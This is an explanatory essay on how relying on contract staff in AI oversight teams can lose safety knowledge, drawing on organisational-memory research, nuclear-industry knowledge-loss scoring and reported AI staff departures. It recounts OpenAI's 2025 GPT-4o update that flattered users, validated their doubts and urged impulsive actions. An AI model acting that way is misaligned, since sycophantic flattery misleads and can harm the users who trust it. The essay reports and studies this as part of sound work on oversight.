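# Contract staffing and the loss of safety knowledge in AI oversight

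## What contract staffing and safety knowledge mean in AI oversight

AI oversight is the work of checking how an AI system behaves and stepping in when it behaves badly. Companies that build AI systems do this work, and so do the banks, hospitals and public agencies that use them. Some of the people doing it are employees, and others are contract staff, whom the organisation pays directly or through another company but does not employ. Contract staffing lets an organisation grow a team quickly and buy skills it lacks. But people who watch a system for long enough learn things about it that are not written down, and if they leave, or only ever saw a small part of the system, the organisation may know less about it than it thinks.

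An AI system's oversight function consists of the people and procedures that test, review, monitor and approve the system and investigate its failures. The host is the organisation that contractors work for, and it stays responsible for the system whoever carries out these tasks.

### What an oversight function does

Oversight at a developer begins before release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps for an update to ChatGPT. Automated tests on fixed sets of questions measure qualities such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff then talk to the new version, a step the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety tests, mostly about malicious users, can block a launch. People inside and outside the company also red-team the most capable models, attacking them as an adversary would. A small number of users then try the update,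 and someone decides whether to launch it.

Safety work continues after a model is released. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, asks them to monitor a model until they retire it and to trace the events that led to any serious incident. They must also report these incidents to the EU's AI Office, within two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

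People also read and rate what the system produces. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and critique the replies. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) puts the number of contractors helping to improve its models in the thousands. Their job is to make the model better, which is not quite the same as overseeing it, but someone who reads replies all day is well placed to notice when the model starts doing something odd.

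A company that uses someone else's model has fewer oversight tasks than the developer. It tests the model on its own cases, samples the outputs, handles complaints and decides when to switch the system off. It usually depends on the developer to tell it what has changed inside the model.

### Who counts as contract staff

The arrangements differ mainly in who employs a person and who directs the daily work.

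| Arrangement | Employer | Who directs the daily work |
|---|---|---|
| Agency worker | A staffing agency | The host |
| Vendor-run team | The vendor | The vendor, to the host's instructions |
| Freelancer | None (self-employed) | The freelancer, within an agreed task |
| Outside firm | The firm | The firm, which delivers a result such as a test report |
| Fixed-term employee | The host | The host |

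Fixed-term employees are included for contrast. They have a leaving date, as many contractors do, but they are on the host's payroll, so they are not contract staff. An embedded contractor is one whom the host trains, assesses and supervises under its own arrangements, as it would an employee, and could come from any of the other rows. An external evaluator is an outside body that tests a developer's systems or investigates its incidents. It is hired partly for its independence, so some distance from the host is intended.

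Red-teaming draws on nearly all of these. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes salaried teams, invited experts, crowdworkers supplied by vendors, specialist firms and volunteers. Employees tend to have secure jobs and understand how the models work, though they may be unable to refuse a task or raise concerns in public. Outsourced workers have less security and little prospect of a career in the work. The essay draws on the researchers' earlier studies of this kind of labour and offers no new data, so it is more useful for seeing the range of arrangements than for judging how common each one is.

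### Three kinds of safety knowledge

Suppose an insurance company runs a chatbot that answers questions about its policies, and a reviewer named Marta has read its conversations for three years. Her safety knowledge is an example of what could be lost.

Marta knows that when a customer pastes in a long email chain, the chatbot tends to treat sentences in the emails as company policy. This is a system quirk, an undocumented behavior of a particular system.

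She also remembers the spring when the chatbot told several customers that storm cover included flood damage. An outdated leaflet in its reference files caused the error, and the team added a filter that holds back any answer about floods until a person has read it. This knowledge is incident history, which covers what went wrong or nearly went wrong, why, and what people changed as a result. A successor who didn't know this history might remove the filter because it slows replies.

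Marta reads a conversation in which a customer asks a chatbot three times, in slightly different words, how soon a new life insurance policy on her husband would pay out. The chatbot answers correctly each time and the conversation breaks no rule, but Marta calls the duty manager. She is using oversight judgment, the ability to tell which doubtful cases matter and when to escalate or stop.

Safety knowledge is all three together, and some are harder to write down than others. The email quirk would take a sentence and the flood story a page. Marta might struggle to explain the telephone call at all, since many customers ask the same question several times.

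The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of this difficulty in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). He observed that people can ride a bicycle without being able to say how they keep their balance, and can recognise a face without being able to list the features they recognise it by. According to Polanyi, a skilled person attends to the whole and relies on the details without attending to them. Focusing on the details spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Medical students learn symptoms from textbooks, but that knowledge is useless until they have learned to apply it at the bedside.

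Polanyi thought skill could be partly analyzed. Motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill, and teachers can point to examples, but the learner still has to discover the knack of putting the pieces together. Similarly, a file of the conversations Marta escalated, with her comments, would only partly help her successor.

Tacit knowledge now has a broader everyday meaning, covering knowledge that people use but have not written down or cannot fully write down. Anyone planning a handover needs to distinguish the two kinds. Marta could write down the first kind in an afternoon, but her successor probably has to learn the second by sitting beside her and working through cases.

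OpenAI's 2025 account describes an April update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The automated tests had generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI launched the update anyway, began withdrawing it three days later and called the launch the wrong decision.

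A single case chosen in hindsight is weak evidence for trusting hunches, because the account doesn't include how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out fine. Contracting also had nothing to do with the failure, since the testers were the company's own experts and the company heard their concerns and overruled them. Keeping knowledgeable people is of limited use if the host has no settled way to act on what they notice.

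### Where an organisation keeps what it knows

After the withdrawal, OpenAI committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and letting testers' impressions block a launch even when the metrics look good. This turned a vague feeling among a few testers into a procedure that can remain after they leave. Such procedures are part of what management researchers call organisational memory, which is what an organisation retains from its past in people, records, routines and tools.

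The standard account of organisational memory is by James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson, from 1991. They defined it as stored information from an organisation's history that can be "brought to bear on present decisions" (quoted in Fiedler and Welpe, 2010, *How do organizations remember?*). On this definition, a record that nobody can find or interpret when a decision comes up would not count for much.

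Walsh and Ungson located the memory in five places within the organisation. Individuals hold recollections, as Marta does. Culture holds shared ways of seeing a problem, such as a team's habit of mentioning anything strange. Procedures, which they called transformations, preserve past lessons in the steps people follow, as the flood filter does. Structure preserves them in roles, for instance through a rule about who signs off a change. The last place is the physical workplace. Marta may sit within earshot of the engineers, unlike a vendor's team in another country.

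Their scheme left out internal files and databases, which Ackerman and Halverson, in *Considering an Organization's Memory*, took to be an oversight. The omission would be serious in AI work, where those records include test sets, incident tickets and conversation logs. Contract staffing also raises the question of who owns the files. A vendor may keep its reviewers' notes and working guidelines on its own systems, so when the contract ends the host may find that it does not own the reasoning behind its ratings.

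If hotlines are any guide, a host can keep every record and still lose knowledge when the person who knew where to look leaves. Over 18 months, Ackerman and Halverson studied a telephone hotline that answered employees' questions about benefits, and they analysed one call closely. In its opening moments, the agent used three software systems, the telephone system and a piece of scrap paper. Most of her mental effort went into knowing which of them to use.

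The theory went well beyond the evidence. Walsh and Ungson cited no quantitative study, and Fiedler and Welpe were among the first to test the idea, with a survey of 122 respondents at firms in German-speaking Europe. Standardised procedures were associated with better organisational memory, and writing knowledge down accounted for all of that link. The result is encouraging for documentation, but the firms were mainly in consulting, finance, cars and electrical goods, and this kind of survey cannot establish whether the procedures or the better memory came first.

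### From contract staffing to worse oversight

The argument against heavy use of contractors is that they stay for less time than employees or see less of the system, so what they learn leaves with them or they never learn it. The people who remain then miss problems they would otherwise have caught. Each step in this argument is plausible but may not hold.

Length of stay is easy to confuse with contract status. Turnover is the share of staff who leave in a given period, whatever their contract. A team of twenty employees that loses eight people in a year has a turnover of 40%. A vendor's team of twenty that loses two has a turnover of 10% and probably retains more knowledge, although none of its members is on the host's payroll. A board that asks only how many contractors there are will not learn how many staff leave each year.

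Narrow access is more closely tied to contract status, since hosts have secrecy and security reasons to keep incident reports and internal test results from outsiders. A contractor who sees only a queue of isolated conversations may work there for five years without learning why the flood filter exists. But the host decides how much to show. Under the European Commission's code, teams that evaluate a model, including external evaluators, should get its specification and past test results where appropriate. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

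When people leave, their knowledge doesn't have to go with them. If Marta's successor overlaps with her for a month, or if she has kept good notes, much of what she knows stays behind. An employee of ten years who trains nobody can take more away than a contractor on a six-month engagement. A host that loses too much knowledge may no longer be able to judge the work it buys. The nuclear industry calls a host that can still understand, specify, oversee and accept such work an "intelligent customer". *The “Intelligent Customer”*, from Human Factors 101, suggests checking whether you could do the work yourself if the contractor disappeared.

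Losing knowledge does not always make oversight worse, because the knowledge may already have been out of date. Knowledge depreciation is the rate at which the benefit of past experience fades, and where it is high, a departure does less harm. Automated tests may also catch what a departed reviewer would have caught, and a newcomer may notice something that reviewer had stopped seeing. One way to check whether oversight has worsened is a seeded test, in which the host places known problem cases among ordinary work and counts how many the reviewers catch. Even then, comparisons between contractors and employees need care, because the host may well give contractors the more routine cases.

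### How AI differs from a reactor or an aircraft

No published study appears to have traced the whole path from contract staffing to the loss of safety knowledge in AI oversight. The closest evidence comes from research on organisational memory and from nuclear sites, aircraft maintenance and offshore oil, where contractors have long done safety-critical work. This evidence applies by analogy, and AI systems differ from the equipment in those industries in ways that could make the loss of knowledge more or less severe.

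AI models change much faster than reactors or airliners, which can stay in service for decades. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Much of what Marta knows about a model's quirks could be out of date with the next version, so losing her may harm her employer less than losing an equally experienced operator would harm a power station. Her sense of which conversations are worrying should stay useful for longer, as should her memory of which kinds of change have caused trouble before.

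No one writes a full specification of how an AI model will behave. Engineers design a pump to a stated pressure, but a model's behaviour emerges from training, and even developers often find it difficult to predict, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Old plants also behave in undocumented ways, so this is a difference of degree. But people overseeing AI have to rely more on experience because the documents cover less, so evidence from older industries probably understates how much is lost when one of them leaves.

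Finally, engineers can often replay an AI failure, which is impossible with a burst pipe. If the host has kept the conversation and still has the same version of the model, someone can run the same input again or change a word and compare the results. A new team can therefore reconstruct much of what its predecessors knew, provided the host kept the right records. Developers who sign the European Commission's code accept that the relevant information is often scattered, and that some of it may have disappeared by the time they learn of a serious incident. They commit to keeping their incident documentation for at least five years. The code's list of what to record includes near misses only where they seem connected to a serious incident, so a near miss that led to nothing may survive only in the memory of whoever noticed it. Logs also contain little about why people acted as they did. Marta's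 employer could replay every wrong answer about floods and still not learn why the team chose to have a person check those replies.

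## Finding out who does the oversight work

Before Marta's employer can protect what its reviewers know, it has to find out who the reviewers are. The payroll omits everyone on a contract, and an organisation chart may leave out a vendor's staff. A more useful record is a table with one row for each oversight task. Each row lists the employer of the person who does the task, how long that person has worked on the system, what they can see, and who makes the decision that follows.

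### Drawing up the map

A search for the people who do oversight work should start with tasks rather than departments, because several departments may do the same kind of work. According to Gillespie and colleagues, people who red-team at technology companies may belong to responsible-AI groups, trust and safety divisions, or legal and compliance teams, and some small-scale testing happens throughout product development. A manager who asks only the official red team will miss the people doing this work elsewhere in the company.

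The insurer could find people missing from the table by listing everyone who handled the flood error, from the person who read the first complaint to the manager who approved the filter. It could then do the same for the last routine update to the chatbot, and add a row for anyone on either list who doesn't have one.

The employer column can be hard to fill in because a vendor may hire freelancers or borrow another company's staff. The host should record both who pays each person and who directs their daily work, and it may have to ask the vendor for this information.

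Length of service should mean time on this system. A tester with ten years in computer security who joined on Monday is skilled at finding weaknesses but doesn't yet know this chatbot's quirks. The median, the middle value when everyone's length of service is put in order, can describe a team better than the average. If nine reviewers have been there for two months and a tenth for ten years, the median is two months but the average is almost fourteen. The table should also include the number who left in the past year, because a team can look stable when counted even if half its members were replaced during that year.

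Job descriptions are a poor guide to what information people can see. Sitting beside someone for an hour and asking them to open every tool and file they use is more reliable. A reviewer who can see a queue of conversations but not complaints can't tell whether a strange answer is new or has occurred many times before.

The last column should list who can stop an update, hold back an answer or switch the system off, and what information reaches them. When OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, the testers' unease had reached the decision-makers, who overruled it. If a vendor's team leader chooses what to pass on, the same unease might never reach the decision-makers.

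A board member or regulator can ask the host for this table. Anyone without that access has to rely on news reports, leaks and what companies choose to publish, which reveal much more about some columns than others.

### Contractors who rate and review

The most detailed public information is about people who rate chatbot replies, such as the hundreds of contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily. According to Cox, a contractor picks a task from a dashboard, reads a real user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of replies. The dashboard leaves out the username, but it sometimes includes a summary of what the person has previously used ChatGPT for and where they may live. OpenAI filters conversations to remove personal details but acknowledges that some get through.

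Project Lily's contractors train the model to be less sycophantic, and their instructions are to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns". Their work is separate from OpenAI's reviews of conversations in which it detects a user planning to hurt someone. A map of oversight work that included only teams with "safety" in their name would miss these contractors.

OpenAI's contractor projects can include more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document that Cox obtained. Two of the contractors he interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to help train AI models, so their entry in the employer column would be Mercor, not OpenAI.

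Some contractors check the work of others, partly to catch people who use AI to do their rating. Under their instructions, they may not use AI-detection tools, which are described as unreliable, and must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". This is close to Polanyi's account of skill. They also may not tell raters why they suspect AI use, since raters who knew the signs could hide them. That is a sensible precaution, but a rater under suspicion learns nothing from the feedback, and the skill of spotting AI text stays with those who already have it.

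Contractors share some of this skill informally. One told Cox that people post examples in Slack channels and ask "Is this AI?", and that the answer is usually yes. A new reviewer could learn a lot from these channels. The host should find out who owns them and whether anyone could still read them after the contract ended.

The rule against AI use causes turnover. One contractor said that people lose their jobs over it "all the time", and Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. Neither gave a number. Another contractor, who had helped train models for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A few anonymous interviews can't show how common this is, but they are a reason not to assume that everyone listed on a map is learning about the system.

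Pay and conditions probably affect how long people stay. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* combines a survey of 160 US data workers with 15 interviews. Workers like these train and test AI models for large technology companies, often through a chain of contractors. The report quotes Kirn Gill II, a search quality rater who works on Google products, who described such workers as "little more than employee ID numbers".

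Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week, or about $22,600 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. More than half of those with a time target for each task felt it was often too short to work accurately, and 87% of all respondents regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

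People in such jobs have good reason to look for better ones, but the survey's headline figures don't include how many did. A union that campaigns on these issues helped run the survey, and 160 people are a small sample of a workforce that may exceed ten thousand on one company's projects. The findings suggest that a host should ask its vendors about turnover, but they don't show how high turnover is at those vendors.

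Red-teaming has also relied on people who were not employees. Gillespie and colleagues describe an early Anthropic project in which several hundred untrained crowdworkers tried to make a chatbot behave badly and then judged for themselves whether its replies were harmful. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, most of them from trust and safety or cybersecurity. Companies often offered such experts publicity, free use of their models or job opportunities instead of money. These arrangements may have changed considerably since then, and Gillespie and colleagues note that outside researchers have had little opportunity to study commercial red teams.

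### Oversight work that is not public

Almost all the contractors in these accounts rate replies, check other people's ratings or attack models to find weaknesses. Little is public about contractors who write safety policies, investigate incidents or advise on releases. Perhaps employees do nearly all of that work, or perhaps nobody has reported on the contractors who do it. We therefore can't conclude from the number of raters that contractors dominate AI oversight. OpenAI could, for example, replace every rater on Project Lily without changing who decides whether to launch a model.

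The documents that developers publish with their models are of limited help. OpenAI calls its version a system card. *OpenAI安全团队持续地震！负责人离职，三名员工因泄密被开* (程, 2026), a Chinese-language article, lists the card's main contents as the training methods, the safety evaluations, the model's abilities in dangerous fields such as biology and cyberattacks, the safeguards and the remaining risks. These all concern the model, so an auditor who wants to know how many of the evaluators have since left will have to ask the company.

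Nor do AI developers appear to publish how long their contract reviewers stay, which matters at least as much as how many there are.

### Employees leave too

Public information about employees has the opposite gap. News reports give names, job titles and dates of departure, but not how many colleagues stayed.

In August 2026 OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, described this as part of a restructuring. When a company disbands a team, the members may take what they know to new posts in the same company. But the team's structure of roles is lost, and Walsh and Ungson counted such structures among the places where organisational memory is held. An engineer with a question about an old test result may no longer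 know whom to ask.

Less than two months later, David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced that he had quit. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had spent three and a half years at the company and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. If those launches were spread over his whole time there, that averages one every three and a half months.

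Robinson also worked on the Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks OpenAI tracks and the tests and safeguards it requires once a model reaches a given level of ability. Reuters credits him with helping to draft it, while 程 calls him the main drafter of the second version. A successor can still read the framework and the 12 reports, but Robinson's memory of the arguments behind them, including what the drafters considered and rejected, is harder to replace. On October 3, 程 noted that OpenAI had not announced a successor.

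Robinson himself complained instead, in an essay for *The Atlantic*, that OpenAI was moving too fast to take enough care. He argued that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. A spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage and secure, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. Constantin also reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026) that OpenAI was tightening security in its research and testing systems, improving live monitoring and working more with outside testers.

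The exchange is not evidence that departures have made OpenAI's oversight worse, since neither side addressed that question. Outside testers could add knowledge the company lacks, but much of what they learn will stay with them unless OpenAI arranges to keep it.

Robinson's departure was one of several. Gizmodo's timeline of turnover in OpenAI's safety leadership begins with Jan Leike, whose Superalignment team OpenAI dissolved when he left in May 2024. Miles Brundage, who led work on readiness for highly capable AI, left that October, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left about a year later. The timeline also includes Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, the team in which Robinson worked. OpenAI also fired three safety researchers at about the time Robinson quit. According to Korbak, Wang and Balesni in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, one of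 the three had been the technical contact for the outside evaluator METR during an incident investigation.

Other developers also lose people. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent public resignations across OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. They included Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. Another was Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI who left over advertising in ChatGPT, so not all of these were losses to an oversight function.

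None of this gives a turnover rate, and the coverage is skewed towards well-known people. Reporters write about a head of safety resigning, but a vendor can replace half its reviewers without anyone outside noticing. Readers who rely on the news might conclude that AI companies mainly lose senior employees, when contract reviewers may be leaving much faster.

### An example with thirty people

Suppose Marta's employer, the insurer, has since hired a vendor to read the chatbot's ordinary conversations. The insurer now has thirty people in its oversight function and has filled each post that fell vacant. The figures are invented.

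| Task | Who does it | Median time on the system | Left in the past year | What they can see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and rating sampled conversations | 14 vendor staff | 7 months | 9 | One conversation at a time, and the rating guidelines | The vendor's team leader, on what to pass on |
| Second look at doubtful conversations | 3 employees, including Marta | 2 years | 0 | What the vendor passes on, complaints and incident reports | The duty manager |
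| Testing updates | 1 employee and 3 agency workers | 10 months | 2 | Test cases and past results | The employee, who leads the testing |
| Red-teaming before major updates | 2 people from an outside firm | 3 weeks | 2 | What a customer sees | The head of oversight, on what to fix |
| Running filters and alerts | 2 employees and 2 agency workers | 14 months | 1 | Logs, filters and alerts | The engineer on duty |
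| Investigating incidents | 2 employees, one on a fixed term | 8 months | 2 | Everything | The head of oversight |
| Approving updates and switching the chatbot off | 1 employee, the head of oversight | 2 years | 0 | Test summaries and a weekly report | The head of oversight |

Contract staff fill 21 of the 30 posts, or 70%. Fourteen of them left in the past year, a turnover of 67%, compared with two of the nine employees, or 22%. A board that saw only these totals would probably worry about the vendor and feel fairly comfortable about the employees.

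The rows suggest different priorities. Both employees who left were incident investigators, so no current investigator has been there for a full year. If the flood error happened twenty months ago, neither of them was there. One of the engineers was there, an agency worker who has been on the system for forty months and whose contract ends in March. Marta remembers the error too, but the engineer on duty decides whether to remove a filter, and that engineer's job doesn't involve asking her.

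The vendor's turnover matters because Marta now sees only what the vendor passes on. A vendor reader following the guidelines would probably give the conversation about the husband's life insurance a good rating, since every answer was correct, and move on. Marta still works for the insurer and would have made the telephone call, but the conversation would never reach her.

The vendor's team may, however, be less fragile than it looks. If its leader has been there since the contract began and discusses odd cases with each new reader, the team may have lost little knowledge through the nine departures. The insurer would have to ask, because one long-serving person may not show up in a median. The insurer should also date the table and redo it after a change of vendor or a reorganisation.

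Even an accurate table records only where people work and for how long, so it can't distinguish Marta from a colleague who has sat beside her for two years and noticed none of the things she has.

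## Identifying knowledge that would leave with a person

The insurer would have little reason to worry about losing Marta if a good recruit could learn in a week to spot what she notices and her colleague misses. Some of the best evidence that such knowledge can be slow and expensive to replace comes from nuclear weapons programs, where governments had the money and the motive to write everything down.

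### Evidence from nuclear weapons

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether the world could lose the ability to make these weapons if people stopped designing them. They interviewed American designers and compared the histories of several countries' programmes. The designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, built on well-established physics. But the designers explained that the programs were approximations, and that it took experience to know which results to trust (version reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic". A newcomer with the right scientific background needed about five years to become useful, working alongside senior designers who reviewed each proposal.

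The Soviet Union and Britain found that documents saved them less work than they had hoped when they built their own atomic bombs. A spy gave the Soviet team a detailed diagram and description of an American bomb, but the team still needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the original American project had taken. The British had scientists who had worked on the American project and wrote a manual from memory, but they still needed five years and had to redo much of the work.

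MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledged that this comparison has weaknesses. Both countries also had to produce the nuclear material, and Britain had fewer resources, so missing know-how can't account for all the extra years. The designers may also have stressed their own judgment because it was an argument against a ban on nuclear tests, although the minority who favoured a ban did not deny that judgment mattered. An AI reviewer's skill surely takes much less than five years to learn, but a competent review team with good documents can probably still have a lot to relearn.

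The United States later had trouble remaking Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish a submarine-launched model. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s, almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained.

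The NNSA recognised this from the start and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. But it dropped the idea of a substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. It planned to spend two years relearning the process in a new factory, which opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches proved faulty. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

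The GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing a substitute, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant ready while it waited.

Accounts differ on how much of that to blame on lost knowledge. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied having lost the recipe but conceded that losing experienced staff had complicated its task. The Center read the audit as evidence of mismanagement, not missing expertise. The GAO criticised the management and noted that the delay in opening the factory was almost exactly as long as the programme's delay. Both explanations can be true, since the loss of staff created a risk that better planning could have made much less damaging.

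Interviewing the old staff might not have been enough to recover the process for making Fogbank, a material used in nuclear weapons. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. *Curating the Stockpile*, a comment on the same episode by the campaign group NukeWatch, points to an impurity as the key. If the original workers never realised that the impurity mattered, they could not have told anyone about it.

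### Scoring people and posts

Few organisations can study everyone in this depth, so they need a way to decide whom to study first. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government-owned power company, faced this problem at its nuclear plants. About 35% of the nuclear workforce had retired in six years, and about as many more would become eligible to retire within five, according to *Approach of TVA nuclear to retaining critical knowledge in an ageing workforce* (2006).

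TVA scored each person from 1 to 5 on how soon they would leave and on how hard it would be to refill their post, then multiplied the two scores. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later published the method for other nuclear organisations. These scales are slightly shortened from the IAEA's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*.

| Score | Expected departure | Difficulty of refilling the post |
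|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or the next fiscal year | Critical, undocumented and specific to the site; 3–5 years of training; no replacement ready |
| 4 | Third year | Critical, but partly documented or known at other sites; 2–4 years of training |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important, but documented or known to others on site; 1–2 years of training |
| 2 | Fifth year | Covered by clear procedures, or not critical; less than a year of training |
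| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common skills; recruits are easy to find and need little training |

If the total is 20 to 25, managers should act immediately, including by making a dated plan to replace the person and have someone work alongside them. At 16 to 19, they should settle how and when they will find a replacement. At 10 to 15, they should look ahead to how the work will get done, and below 10, they should decide whether the post needs refilling.

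Multiplying the scores gives an irreplaceable person with no plans to leave 1 × 5 = 5, the same as someone with common skills who leaves next month. The IAEA therefore wants a plan for every employee whose post scores 5, whatever their leaving date, since people also get promoted or resign. Eskom's *Knowledge Loss Risk Management* (2024), the standard for South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant, is stricter and requires action whenever the post scores 3 or more on a scale with a maximum of 4.

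The IAEA also warns that managers tend to give high performers a high post score. Doing a job well doesn't make the post hard to refill, so the guide recommends that the management team review the scores together. Managers may instead score contractors' posts too low, because a manager who sees only a vendor's output may not realise that one person produces most of it.

### Adapting the scores to contractors

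Eskom applies its approach to outside service providers as well as its own staff, but does not give the providers a separate timescale. Contractors need one, because almost all of them would score 5 on a scale measured in years.

Departure dates are easier to get for contractors than for employees. TVA had to ask its staff when they planned to retire, and about 80% answered. A contractor's end date is in the contract, although contracts get renewed and people leave early.

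The cut-offs used here are an untested adaptation. A contract that ends within three months scores 5, within six months 4, within a year 3, and within two years 2. A contract with a later end date, or none, scores 1. The descriptions for refilling a post stay the same, except that training takes months instead of years, because the insurer's chatbot is only a few years old.

Suppose the insurer scores four of its posts in early January.

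| Post | Leaves | Leaving score | Post score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor reader, rating ordinary conversations | February | 5 | 1: guidelines exist and new readers learn them in days | 5 |
| Vendor's team leader, choosing what to pass on | September, when the vendor's contract ends | 3 | 4: the guidelines cover only some of these choices | 12 |
| Agency engineer, running filters and alerts | March | 5 | 4: some notes exist, and Marta remembers part of the history | 20 |
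| Marta, taking a second look at doubtful conversations | No date | 1 | 5: her colleagues don't escalate the cases she does, and no document explains her choices | 5 |

The engineer is the first priority, and someone should start working alongside them this month. On the IAEA's original timescale, the team leader would also have scored 20, which would have hidden the difference between two months' notice and nine. Marta and the reader have the same total score, but Marta needs a plan and the reader doesn't, because her post score is 5. On the map of who does what, the vendor's readers had looked like the problem because nine of them left in a year.

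Scores for individuals can't show that the whole vendor team would leave on the same day. To show losses across a group, the IAEA suggests a second table that lists each skill, how many people the organisation needs with it, and how many it will have after the expected departures. The insurer now has fourteen people reading ordinary conversations and would have none in October.

Once the insurer has chosen the engineer, it has to decide what to ask about. TVA scored each piece of knowledge for importance, rarity and difficulty of recovery, using 1, 3 or 5 for low, moderate or high, and multiplied the three scores. *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations* (Boyles, 2006) reproduces the worksheet. The engineer's sense of which alerts are false alarms might score 3 × 5 × 5 = 75, because nobody else has it and it took years to acquire. The reason for the flood filter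 might score 5 × 3 × 1 = 15, because Marta remembers it too and could explain it in a page. The insurer should therefore spend most of the months before March on the alerts, but it should also write the page about the filter because that would take so little time.

All these scores are judgments, and a post that scores 4 is not twice as hard to refill as one that scores 2. They are useful for ranking people and for making managers give reasons. The IAEA reports that many nuclear organisations have used the method successfully, but one of its measures of success is whether organisations carry out more than 80% of their plans, which a plant could do without knowing whether its new staff had learned anything.

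### Two practical checks

A manager's score is a guess about what the documents leave out. The insurer can check it by having a newcomer attempt the work using only the documents. The newcomer should be competent in the field but new to this system, because a complete beginner would also fail for lack of general skill, which the insurer could replace by hiring.

To check the engineer's post, the insurer could pick a dozen past alerts, including some that turned out to be serious and some that only looked serious. The newcomer works through them on a copy of the system, without help, and writes down every question they would have liked to ask. This list of questions is the most useful result. The engineer then answers them, and the insurer adds to the documents any answer that fits in a few sentences. If the engineer can only reply "you'd have to see a few of them", the newcomer needs to learn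 by sitting beside the engineer. Where the two disagree about an alert, the insurer should check what actually happened, because the engineer may have been wrong.

The check will also find gaps unrelated to tacit knowledge. According to the IAEA's *Knowledge Management Perspectives on Outsourcing in Operating Nuclear Power Plants*, the simplest and most common way to lose knowledge through outsourcing is that a contractor doesn't hand over all the information it should. The remedy may be simply to ask the vendor for a missing file.

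The newcomer can ask only about what comes up in the chosen cases, so the insurer should also interview the person who is leaving. Broad questions such as "What do you know that nobody else does?" are hard to answer. TVA's questionnaire has more specific ones, about patterns that come before a failure, shortcuts in diagnosis, past major errors, and readings that seem to indicate a problem but are routine. These are easier to answer if the interviewer starts with the last case that surprised the person and asks what they expected to happen, what they noticed first, what they checked, and what a new colleague would probably have done. Marta might describe the life insurance conversation and mention that the third rewording of the question was what bothered her, though she might never have thought of that as a rule.

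People may hold back what they know. The IAEA notes that some staff regard their knowledge as their own property or fear that nobody will need them once they have shared it. A contractor waiting to hear about a renewal has more reason than most to feel this way, so the interview should take place during paid hours and after the renewal decision.

### Is the work too standardised for this to matter?

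A manager could object that much AI oversight is deliberately standardised. Guidelines, checklists and automated tests let many people do the work in the same way, so little should be lost when one of them leaves. The scoring method allows for this by giving a post with clear procedures and short training a score of no more than 2.

Nuclear plants also run largely on written instructions. For *A Discussion of Core Competencies* (2005), Wahlström, Kettunen and colleagues interviewed 15 people at two nuclear operators in Sweden and Finland. Many of them thought that staff had to understand the systems they worked on as well as know the instructions. The sample was small, and the interviewees were talking about their own expertise. How far their view applies to AI oversight probably depends on the task, and nobody appears to have measured it.

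The argument that contract staff are interchangeable is most convincing for rating. A reader with good guidelines can score most replies after a short training, and the insurer could replace a rater without losing much knowledge. The exceptions are decisions that the guidelines leave open, such as what counts as a safety concern worth escalating. A vendor could have forty interchangeable raters and one person whom everybody asks about the odd cases, and that person's post needs its own score.

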